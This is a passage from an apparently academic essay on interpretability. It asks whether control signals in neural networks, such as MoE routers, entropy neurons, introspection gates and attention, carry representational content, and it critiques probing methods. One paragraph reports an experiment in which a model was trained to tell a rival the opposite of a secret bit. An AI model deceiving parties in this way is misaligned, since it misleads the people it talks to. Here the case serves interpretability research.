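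Assigning tokens to experts with a random table worked better than using the learned router, while sending similar tokens to the same expert made performance worse. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens are the ones a model most needs to tell apart, so it helps to give them different experts. But choosing experts by position was no better than having no experts, so the choice has to carry information about the token.

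The table's advantage over learned routing depends on the setting. With five layers of 16 experts each, the table did slightly worse than the best learned router (23.21 versus 23.00). It also did worse than the learned router on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens.

More recent results are similar. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found that fixed and other simplified forms of routing raised perplexity by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, though they ran each one just once. *Self-Routing* (2026) removed the router's weights and took the scores directly from the hidden state. This remained competitive with a learned router, while random routing did substantially worse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports routing with lookup tables in the first few layers of a large model.

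The success of a fixed table shows that much of the benefit of experts doesn't require semantic routing. Learned routers may still use meaning, because two methods can perform equally well for different reasons. An arbitrary code can also have content, as words do, if something learns to use it. However, a table indexed by the current token can never misidentify that token, so it fails Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible.

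The last row of the table is more of a problem for the thesis, although Roller and colleagues don't discuss it in these terms. They chose the expert using the next token, the one the model was supposed to predict. The vocabulary had 8,008 tokens, so each expert had only about 125 possible answers to choose from on average, and perplexity fell to 1.97. The payload was the same kind of hidden state as before and didn't include the answer in advance. Nearly all the improvement came from the information in the choice of expert.

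This is an extreme form of Cummins's control-implicit information. The choice of expert carries information about the next token, the expert uses it, and a wrong choice would misrepresent that token to the expert, which satisfies Harding's criteria rather well. No real router has access to the next token, and perplexity was 25.02 when another model's predictions were used instead. But the experiment still counts against the premise that a control signal contributes only selection, because it shows that a signal can convey information by selecting an expert, even without changing the expert's input.

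### When the expert uses what the router read

In an ordinary router, the information behind the choice is also in the payload. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain why a trained expert might come to use the very direction that selected it. Let $r_i$ be the router's row for expert $i$, and let $w_{i,k}$ be the input weights of one neuron in that expert. When a token with vector $x$ goes to the expert, the gradients of the loss are

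$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\,x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,k}\,x$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. In plain gradient descent, each step therefore adds some multiple of the same vector to both sets of weights. Over training, the router's row and the expert's neurons become weighted sums of the same tokens.

The weightings can differ, so the router's row and a neuron's weights needn't end up parallel. Suppose both start at zero and the expert receives the tokens $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The router's row might become $(0.5, 0.1)$ and the neuron's weights $(0.2, 0.4)$, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.61. In three trained models, Ahrac and colleagues found that experts responded more strongly to tokens with higher router scores. In a DeepSeek model, however, the gate neurons of selected experts responded more strongly than those of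 unselected experts in only 22 of 40 layers.

They also built a router with no learned weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the vectors it has received, and a token goes to the experts whose averages it most resembles. Training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router. So learned routing seems to consist largely of matching a token with the expert's previous tokens. A penalty for uneven use of the experts interferes with this matching. In the layers examined, the average similarity between the router's rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in models trained with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 in models trained without it.

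Ahrac and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether control also serves as content, using OLMoE. They let the router choose experts as usual and held both the choice and the experts' shares fixed. They then removed the component of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row. That component has length $r_i \cdot x / \|r_i\|$, which is the expert's score on a different scale, so removing it took the score that had selected the expert out of its input. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions taken from the expert's own weights, all perpendicular to the router row.

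Hiding the score after the expert was selected raised the loss in 15 of the 16 layers, by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did. If the score only selected the expert, hiding it should have done no particular harm. In layer 13, the loss fell slightly. The increases ranged from 0.001 nats in the first layer to 0.178 in the fifteenth, enough to raise perplexity by about 19%. In all but one layer, at least one control direction mattered more than the router's, though the router's direction was among the top five of 33 in 13 of those layers.

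Experts therefore seem to depend on the direction that selects them, which is evidence against dividing the vector cleanly into control and content. The strong version of the thesis still holds, because under it a signal lacks content only in its control role. The moderate version is harder to defend, because the expert may be using the control signal as information about the input.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that. Tokens reach an expert because they score highly on its router row, so removing the component along that row may take away more of the input than removing a typical control component does. The expert may also depend on the score without using it to distinguish between tokens. If every token it receives has a score of about 5, its weights may have adjusted to a constant 5, and removing the component would then damage the expert's output even though the score doesn't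 indicate which token has arrived.

A better test would replace each token's score component with the average for tokens sent to the same expert, again with the routing fixed. If the loss hardly changed, the expert would need the component to be present but wouldn't use its value. If the loss rose, the expert would be using differences in the score as information about the token. Swapping the components of two tokens routed to the same expert would then help to show what that information is. A defender of the thesis could still attribute it to the signal's role as payload, but a researcher who studied only the signal's effect on routing would miss it.

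## Control components in standard transformers

Standard transformers have no router, so researchers have to identify control components by their effects. A few neurons in the last MLP layer are among the best understood. They change a model's confidence but hardly change its predictions.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Before a transformer multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, it normalises the stream. Apart from some learned constants, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. After the mean is subtracted, the vector can be split into two perpendicular parts: $v$, which the unembedding matrix $W_U$ responds to, and $n$, which lies in directions that $W_U$ almost ignores. Since $W_U n$ is close to zero, the logits are

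$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{W_U\,v}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\|v\|^2 + \|n\|^2}{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. The ignored part disappears from the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so a neuron that makes $n$ longer shrinks every logit by the same factor.

Suppose $v$ has length 10, $n$ is zero, and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 in the ignored directions, the total length doubles to 20 and the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the distribution has higher entropy, so the model is less confident.

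Researchers had already noticed final-layer neurons with large output weights that seemed to have almost no effect on the logits. This was odd, because training penalises large weights. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. The residual stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of them to almost nothing. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

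To test the mechanism, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with the normalisation scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons. Changes in the scale accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Direct logit attribution would miss this part of the effect because it treats the scale as fixed.

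An entropy neuron adds a vector to the stream, which rescales everything else in it. This makes it one of the closest things in a standard transformer to a recurrent network's gate. Ward doesn't discuss such neurons, but an entropy neuron that acted only through this rescaling would be a trigger by Ward's test, because it would have only one way of flattening the output distribution.

Stolfo and colleagues studied when a neuron produces its effect, using sequences in which the same 100 tokens appeared twice. A model can predict the second copy very confidently, and one neuron, number 2378, became much more active on that copy. When they capped its activation at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron works as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing large losses when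 the model is confidently wrong.

The neuron's activity depends on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling the main induction head cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to 4. Replacing that head's output with its average over repeated text cut the activation only to about 8, so most of the response came from a general signal that text was repeating, not from the particular tokens. Adding the same average to the first copy of the text had little effect, which suggests that other components also signal repetition.

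If the neuron has descriptive content, it could represent either that the text is repeating or that the model is likely to be overconfident. The gate that closes at full stops raised the same problem, since its function might concern sentence endings or memories that are no longer useful. Text that repeats exactly to the end would distinguish the two readings of the neuron. High confidence is justified on such text, so the neuron's activity would be a mistake only if it represents likely overconfidence.

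### Removing the normalisation

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the mechanism these neurons act through. They replaced the varying scale in each normalisation step of the GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one step at a time, fine-tuning as they went. On text similar to the training data, the altered models did only slightly worse than the originals.

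In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons topped the list of entropy neurons before and after the model was altered. They still had large output weights and wrote mostly into directions that the unembedding ignores. In the original model, setting all three to their averages lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the altered model, it changed neither. This follows almost directly from the formula, because when $s$ is fixed, a vector that $W_U$ ignores can't affect the logits. The formula doesn't predict that the neurons would keep these weight properties through 500 steps of fine-tuning.

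This is a good test of the claim that a control state means only what it causes, although Baroni and colleagues didn't design it as one. The neuron is still there, but the step that used its output is gone. If the neuron's meaning lies in its effects, it lost that meaning when the model was altered. But if it still responds to repeated text, which Baroni and colleagues didn't check, a probe could decode repetition from it as well as before. By the decoding criterion, it would then have the same content in both models. On Millikan's theory, the neuron might also keep its function for a while, much as an eye with a severed optic nerve is still for seeing.

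The thesis gives a sensible verdict here, since it would be strange to tell someone monitoring the altered model that this neuron regulates confidence. However, the verdict isn't specific to control signals. A vector that stands for Paris would also lose its effects if nothing downstream could read it, and few people would conclude that payloads have no content. The narrower, practical lesson is that a search based on weights alone would find "confidence neurons" in a model where they regulate nothing.

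Ordinary fine-tuning that kept normalisation also weakened the neurons. The missing neurons can't fully explain why the models without normalisation were overconfident. Disabling the top three neurons in an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 Small brought its entropy to the same level as the model without normalisation, but its loss still differed by about 2%. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction.

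The same experiments suggest that this kind of control extends beyond a few neurons. Anything a component adds to the stream changes the stream's length, which rescales what every other component contributed. In the original GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution for attention heads was off by an average of 49% of the true direct effect because it ignores this rescaling. In the altered model, the error was zero. Most heads therefore act as payload and, to a small extent, as control signals.

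### Gates and evidence in a test of introspection

Control can also determine whether a model reports information it has. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Gemma3-27B sometimes answers yes, and in the standard set-up it never answers yes when nothing has been injected.

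When the MLP layers are broken into sparse features, the 200 that most favour the answer "No" over "Yes" are called gates. Many gates are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Earlier layers contain "evidence carriers", which become more active with stronger injections and suppress the gates. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to more general features of text, such as emphatic interjections.

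| Intervention on the gates | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to their values without an injection | Detects the injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Given their values from an injected run, with no injection | Claims to detect one | 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Reset to their values without an injection | Names the concept when made to answer "yes" | 57.7% | 46.2% |

The intervention in the first row is described as ablation, but it restores the gates to their usual activity instead of deleting them. The last row is the most useful for separating control from content. With the gates back on, the model rarely reported an injection. Most of the information about the concept still got through, since the model could name the concept almost half the time when the researchers wrote the start of a positive answer for it.

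The carriers are much harder to isolate because there are hundreds of thousands of them and no small group is essential. Resetting all of them roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, but resetting only the top-ranked ones lowered detection modestly. Resetting the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection, although by direct logit attribution they looked like the natural counterpart of the gates.

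These features add support for "No" rather than multiplying a payload, so they aren't gates in that sense. They are payload with respect to the yes-or-no answer, but control signals with respect to the concept, because they help determine whether the model names it. They arguably also have descriptive content. Many are active just before or within negative answers, and for concepts the model tends to miss, such as "monuments", the top gate stays more active despite the injection. On this reading, the model's answer is false because the gate wrongly indicates that nothing unusual has happened. A sceptic can explain the failure equally well without content, by saying that the carriers didn't suppress a default answer strongly enough.

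The top gate's pattern is much weaker in the model before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing the direction associated with refusals doesn't eliminate the pattern, so it isn't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

### How attention finds a match

An attention head selects tokens by comparing queries with keys. In *When Does Content-Based Routing Work?*, Basu (2026) studied what this comparison depends on, using a 486,000-parameter model. The model read 512 tokens, including a query token, and had to find the same token at least 200 positions away. A separate router scored every pair of positions using two learned matrices, one for queries and one for keys, and passed the best matches to an attention layer. When one ordinary transformer layer processed the tokens first, the router found the right position 98.4% of the time. With random matrices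 in place of the learned ones, it found the right position 2.6% of the time.

Basu concludes that the matching signal lies in a learned subspace that ordinary similarity doesn't reveal. The random-matrix result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the two matrices are drawn independently, they can give a low score even to identical vectors. For example, one might send $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and the other might send it to $(0, 1)$, which gives a perfect match a score of zero. A fairer control would use the same random matrix for both vectors. The better evidence is that vectors for matching tokens had lower cosine similarity than those for random pairs, so searching for vectors that are close together would miss this control signal.

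The size of the subspace is also uncertain. In the trained router, 34 of 128 dimensions held 90% of the weight, but in another experiment a comparison along a single dimension worked 98.8% of the time. The figure of 34 reflects how training distributed the weight, not how many dimensions the task needs.

Finding the right token did not guarantee that the model could use it. With two other ways of preparing the tokens, the router found the right position 99.5% of the time, but the model answered correctly 32.2% of the time with one and 73.0% with the other. The control signal worked equally well in both cases, so the difference came from what the selected positions contained.

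It's unclear how far this applies to ordinary attention heads. The router was trained directly on which position was correct, and the main task only required finding an identical token. Basu's attempts at matching by meaning succeeded 0.6–11% of the time.

### Working-memory gates that training creates

Whether attention acts as a gate depends partly on what the training task requires. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* studies a small transformer on a task where each symbol arrives with a register number and an instruction to store or ignore it. The keys determine which items are available, and editing a query changed which stored item the model used. In the second layer, items marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and items marked "ignore" received 0.4%. Replacing only an item's keys with those it would have had under the other instruction shifted the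 attention accordingly in every case.

In an easier version of the task, each register had its own set of symbols, and ignored items came from another set. The model could learn which symbols to ignore, and it developed neither input gating nor output gating. When the ignored items came from the same symbols as the stored ones, it learned input gating but not output gating. The architecture was the same each time, so having keys and queries isn't enough to give a network these gates.

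Good performance doesn't guarantee gating either. Of 20 models trained on the full task from different starting points, 5 were always right and the other 15 averaged 97.7%. Yet some of those 15 scored as low as 49% on the interventions that test for gating. Gating mattered more on new combinations of symbol and register. Models trained on the full task got 99.7% of these right, compared with 77.2% and 88.6% for models trained on the two easier versions. This comparison is imperfect because the model that scored 88.6% on new combinations scored only 80.8% on those it had seen.

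The keys also complicate the idea that a gate is free of content. Each key carries information about the instruction, the register and the symbol. The query uses the register information to pick an item. The symbol information seems to play no part in the selection, because changing the symbol being compared doesn't change the query's effect on attention. A probe could presumably decode both, but only an intervention shows which one the model uses to select.

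The register information is also a good candidate for descriptive content. If an experimenter changes the key so that an item stored under register 1 appears to belong to register 0, the model compares the new symbol with the wrong item, and it is natural to say that the key misrepresents where the item belongs. This is compatible with the strong version of the thesis only if the content belongs to the key's role as a record and not to its role as a gate, but here the gate works by using the record.

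### Whether routing neurons are easier to read

So far, control components have been harder to label than content, but *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) argues the reverse. Balogh labels 27 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and describes them as a short program that detects when the usual processing has failed and handles the exception. In Balogh's account, the other neurons, about 3,040 of them, hold content and are too entangled to interpret one by one.

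The program is based on a pattern reported in Balogh's earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*. Seven neurons are active on most tokens. Neuron 2123 is active 94.7% of the time when none of the seven is active, and 0.5% of the time when all of them are. None of 1,000 random groups of neurons with similar firing rates showed as strong a pattern, and it was absent from an untrained network. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where all seven were inactive and by 10.1% where all were active.

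The pattern seems real, but it only shows a correlation. Deleting the layer shows that it matters more on some tokens than on others, but doesn't show that neuron 2123 or the other seven control anything. When Balogh zeroed neuron 2123, perplexity changed by less than 0.1%, and zeroing all 20 neurons in the exception-handling part raised it by 2.1%. Balogh accepts this and calls the program "diagnostic, not causal". A neuron isn't a control signal if it only reflects a decision made elsewhere, even if it is easy to interpret.

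Even that conclusion may be wrong, because four of Balogh's named neurons (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues had already studied, in work Balogh doesn't cite. Perplexity is a poor measure of what such neurons do, since they can change a model's confidence while hardly affecting its average loss. Neuron 2123 may be a control signal after all, adjusting confidence instead of handling exceptions.

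This would also explain some of Balogh's puzzling results. Five "core" neurons, including 2123 and 2910, account for 54% of the length of the layer's output on exceptional tokens, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh suggests that the rest of the stream overrides them. Neurons that write where the unembedding can't read would also produce long vectors with little effect on the loss. When all seven common neurons are active, the layer lowers the average probability of the correct token, which Balogh interprets as harm. Yet the earlier paper found that deleting the layer on those tokens makes perplexity worse. A layer that hedges could do both, by slightly lowering the correct token's probability when the model is right and avoiding large losses when it is wrong.

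The labels are also doubtful. Balogh describes the core neurons as pushing the model towards words like "the" and "in", but for the entropy neurons among them, such a list describes only a very small part of the output. Because neurons 584 and 2378 tend to be active together, he treats them as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates. But on repeated text, Stolfo and colleagues found that capping 2378 lowered entropy a great deal, while capping 584 raised it slightly. The earlier paper acknowledges that its descriptions come from looking at the tokens that activate each neuron most, without independent validation. The two papers also differ on basic measurements. With a threshold of 1.0, neuron 2123 is active on 6.2% of tokens in one and 11.3% in the other, though both use about half a million tokens from the same collection of encyclopedia articles.

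The comparison between control and content neurons is unfair because Balogh selected the 27 control neurons for their clear patterns and left the rest as a single group, without trying sparse autoencoders on them. The same procedure would probably make a few neurons look readable in most layers, whatever those neurons did. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of text, so there is little reason yet to think that control is generally easier to read than content.

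The introspection study better supports a more modest claim. It found far fewer gates than evidence carriers, and the gates' effect was easy to describe. But the study selected the gates by that effect, and explaining what turned them off required tracing signals from hundreds of thousands of other features.

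## What decoding a control state shows

When a probe on Mamba's gates can distinguish the right phonebook entry from the others, that doesn't establish that the gates represent relevance. Representation is particularly hard to establish for control states.

### The decoding criterion

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard formulation. A network turns an input $x$ into a state $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and a probe $g$ maps that state to a guess about a property $z$. Under the decoding criterion, the state represents $z$ if some probe from an agreed family satisfies

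$$\Pr\big[g(f_\ell(x)) = z(x)\big] > b$$

on inputs outside its training set, where $b$ is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label. The result depends on the choice of probes and labelled data as well as on the network.

Passing this test supports the claim that the state contains information about $z$. The claim that the network uses this information is stronger, and the claim that the state represents $z$ is stronger still. On Harding's account, a state represents $z$ only if it could misrepresent $z$. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between presence and use with human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar difference in a language model, where probes could read a state that failed to steer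 the model's numerical answers.

A network uses a gate's value because it multiplies the payload by that value, but it may not use every property that a probe can decode from the gate. Suppose a gate is 0.900 at nouns and 0.901 at verbs. A probe that rescales its inputs could separate the two perfectly, even though the gate scales the payload by almost the same amount in both cases.

### Random labels and erased information

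A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word a random label. A probe can predict such labels only by memorising them, so its score on them shows how much it can memorise. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so memorisation could explain far more of its success. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are trivial, since a lookup table with no learned parameters correctly labels every word it has seen.

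Random labels are a weak check on a probe that reads a single gate. A linear probe on one number can only set a threshold, so it can memorise almost nothing. The check matters more for a probe that reads thousands of gates at once.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed that information and measured what the network could still do. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than guessing the most common label. In the language model BERT, probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Deleting coarse parts of speech cut it to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

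Such comparisons are uninformative when the method deletes too much. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but random deletions also lowered it to 12%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions did more damage than the original method in two of three cases, and that mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, avoided the problem. Neither can isolate one property in a single gate, because a gate has only one direction and deleting it erases everything the gate carries.

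### Accurate probes for the wrong property

A probe can easily pick up something other than its label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell three types of reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B, and at one layer the probes were always right. But each type came from its own benchmark, so the probes could succeed by recognising the benchmark. When the researchers used a regression to remove whatever the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to chance.

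That fall was inevitable because the benchmark and reasoning-type labels matched one to one, so removing one would remove the other even if the model did represent reasoning types. The experiment shows that the original probe was uninformative, not that the model lacks the distinction. The steering test is better evidence, since five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one.

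Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why accuracy can't detect this kind of mixture. For example, a score might add 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0.5 if it praises the food. Reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5 and the rest score 0 or 0.5, so the score identifies good service perfectly, even though it also depends on the food. Klein trained service probes on reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54–83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. When the training reviews were balanced, the shift among the most accurate probes was 2–28%. These figures come from only 86 edits that two language models had accepted as clean.

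The fitted direction also depends on the text around the items. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), directions fitted on different halves of the same items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but changing the surrounding prompt reduced it to 0.3749, an angle of about 68°.

### Why reading and changing use different directions

Even a probe that reads the right property may give a poor direction for changing it. Suppose a property raises unit 1 by one on average and leaves unit 2 alone, and both units share some noise, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The classes differ by $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, but the best linear probe uses the noise in unit 2 to cancel some of the noise in unit 1:

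$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto (1, -0.8)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This probe separates the classes by 1.67 standard deviations, compared with 1 for unit 1 alone. But steering along $w$ would also change unit 2, which is unrelated to the property.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three models, holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So the network may still use a property even if deleting or steering along a probe's direction has little effect.

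Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Deleting 16 shared features reversed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The larger effect of the shared features was to be expected, since the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. On held-out data, the shared features reversed 12% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, a smaller gap.

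Probe quality also affects these tests. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared three models' directions for giving up an answer. As probes, the directions scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Deleting the direction changed behaviour only in the third model, which then changed its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. The paper emphasises that even the weakest direction had passed a test of statistical significance.

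A null result also needs a check that the intervention works at all. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), steering at the answer position changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion. The choice of outcome matters too. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that deleting decoded task variables did little more than random deletions. But in mazes, deleting an entire recurrent state cut the rate of valid paths by 32.5% while barely changing the share of correct tokens, so measuring only tokens would have missed most of the damage.

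### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) is the closest test of a control state. To close a bracket correctly, the paper's two-layer transformers had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The attention weight on that bracket is a control signal because it selects where the head gets its information.

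Probes on the last layer partly recovered how deeply the brackets were nested (a correlation of 0.67) and, less well, the distance between them (0.35). Deleting the two main directions for distance did not reduce accuracy, while deleting two random directions reduced it by about 20 percentage points. Deleting the depth direction also had almost no effect. But blocking the single attention link to the right bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

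The network may still use depth and distance. The probes read the stream after the attention step, and the researchers apparently made the deletions there too, after attention had already selected the bracket. When they instead removed the decoded directions from the queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They don't compare this with random removals, and even the smallest removal took out 8 of 64 dimensions, but the result suggests that the decoded properties help cause the routing.

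### Causes mistaken for meanings

A network computes a gate from a vector, so the gate can't carry any information about the input that the vector lacks. If a probe can decode a property from the gate, that property either helped set the gate or correlates with something that did, so it isn't necessarily what the gate means.

For the gate that closes at full stops, the labels "a full stop has occurred" and "a sentence has ended" always agree on text without abbreviations or question marks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing. A probe's accuracy on such text, however high, can't show which of the two labels it reads. Adding "Dr." and question marks to the text would separate them, but that would only identify more precisely what triggers the gate.

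A probe also can't show what closing a gate does. As with the phoneme-boundary detector, a probe for full stops would be equally accurate whether closing the gate erased the old memory or kept new information out.

### States that hardly vary

A probe can learn nothing about a control state that stays constant in its training data. Jayabahu's experiment shows how a constant control state can also distort a probe for the payload. The prompt contained a secret bit, and training rewarded the model for telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu doesn't use the term, but the speaker's role works as a control signal because it determines which of the two the model reports.

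With an ally, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on allies to read the true bit scored 0.006 on rivals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranked the rival cases almost entirely backwards, as we would expect if it followed the rewarded answer. A probe trained on both roles scored 1.000. The first probe's training data left out the switch between roles, so its score alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had lost the true bit. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the result shows that the information was still there, but not how the model used it.

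Control states that rarely change cause a milder version of the problem. If a gate closes once in 1,000 tokens, a decoder that always guesses "open" is right 99.9% of the time, and 10,000 tokens of text contain about ten closures to learn from. An experimenter can instead force the gate shut as often as needed.

### States without a label

Training a probe requires a label, and some control states may not match any human concept. For example, a probe for spices or for C++ directives would give mediocre results on the expert that handles both. A probe trained with the expert's number as the label would be accurate but would not explain what the expert does.

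Labels based on what the network does avoid some of this difficulty. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model the same trivia questions six times, labelled each question by whether any of the answers was correct, and used these labels to find a direction for "unknown". Steering along this direction made the models decline to answer 18–44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied, but only 2–5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. The labels describe only how the models answered under one sampling method, so they don't establish whether the models know the facts.

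Researchers could also get their labels by intervening on the control state itself, as in the proposed probe for how much an extra step of computation helps. Decoding would then support the thesis that researchers should prefer effects.

### Predicting the state instead

An encoding probe does the reverse, predicting the state from known properties of the input. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fit a linear regression with all the properties, then leave one out and measure how much less of the state's variance the regression explains. Because all the properties are in the same regression, their contributions can be compared, and a property isn't automatically credited with variance that a correlated property explains.

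How accurately probes decode a feature can differ sharply from how much of the state's variance that feature explains. In the speech model wav2vec2, probes identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but sounds explained more of the variance than speakers did. After researchers trained the model to recognise speakers, probes could still partly decode sounds from its top layers, although sounds explained almost none of the variance there.

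Encoding probes seem well suited to single gates, because they test which properties of the text explain the gate's value. In the earlier 100-token text, the gate closes at five sentence endings and at the dot in "Dr.". A decoding probe for sentence endings classifies 99 of the 100 tokens correctly, so it appears successful. An encoding probe that uses only sentence endings leaves 17.5% of the gate's variance unexplained, while one that uses only dots explains all of it. When the regression includes both properties, removing sentence endings doesn't change the fit, so the gate follows the dots.

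A large unexplained share also suggests that the list of properties is incomplete, which an ordinary probe can't show. But the unexplained part may be an unfamiliar concept, an interaction between known ones, or an arbitrary choice that means nothing. For example, a linear encoding probe given "quotation" and "question" as separate properties would poorly predict a gate that opens when exactly one of them applies.

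Variance is also a poor measure of importance. In a layer with many gates, a gate that rarely closes contributes little to the total variance, even if closing it erases the whole memory, so researchers should fit each gate separately. Shen and colleagues note that the method is observational and depends on the chosen properties. It can describe what triggers a gate, but not what the gate does.

### What decoding is good for

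Decoding takes little compute. One run over a text records all 7,168 gates of the Mamba-2 model in the phonebook study, while testing each gate separately with an intervention would take 7,168 more runs. Researchers can therefore search a large collection of text for the moments when a control state becomes active, and intervene only at those moments.

Some control states can be decoded without a probe. Sharma and colleagues compared the attention weights directly with the known position of the right bracket. This let them follow the mechanism through training, and they found it was already strong after 5,000 of 500,000 steps.

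However, a probe can show when information becomes available in a network, but not when the network depends on it most. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the loss was to the directions that encode 12 properties as two models trained. For parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while probes continued to decode the property well.

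### What a successful probe still needs

Decoding alone can show only that a control state contains some information, and only if the state varies and the data separate the rival labels. This is the least interesting conclusion to draw, since nearly every gate carries some information about the input. A better question is what the gate adds. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a state provides beyond a baseline, such as the identity of the current token. If a probe is already given the positions of the dots, a gate that closes at every dot adds nothing, while one that closed only at real sentence endings would add information about which dots end sentences.

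To show that the network uses the information, researchers need to change the gate on inputs that differ in the property, hold the payload fixed, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Even a strong effect may not show that the label is correct. In a recurrent network that predicts how its environment will change, deleting a "confusion" direction had more effect than deleting any of 50 random ones, even ten steps later. Yet *Reading the Room* (2026) concludes that the direction registers unreliable states but does not make them unreliable.

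Inferring that a gate represents something also requires a standard for when it misrepresents, which a probe can't provide. Suppose a probe for sentence endings wrongly detects one at "Dr." The gate may have misrepresented the text, or it may never have represented sentence endings, and the probe's error would look the same in both cases. If later components corrected the gate's signal, that would favour the first explanation.

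## Causal abstraction as a criterion for control states

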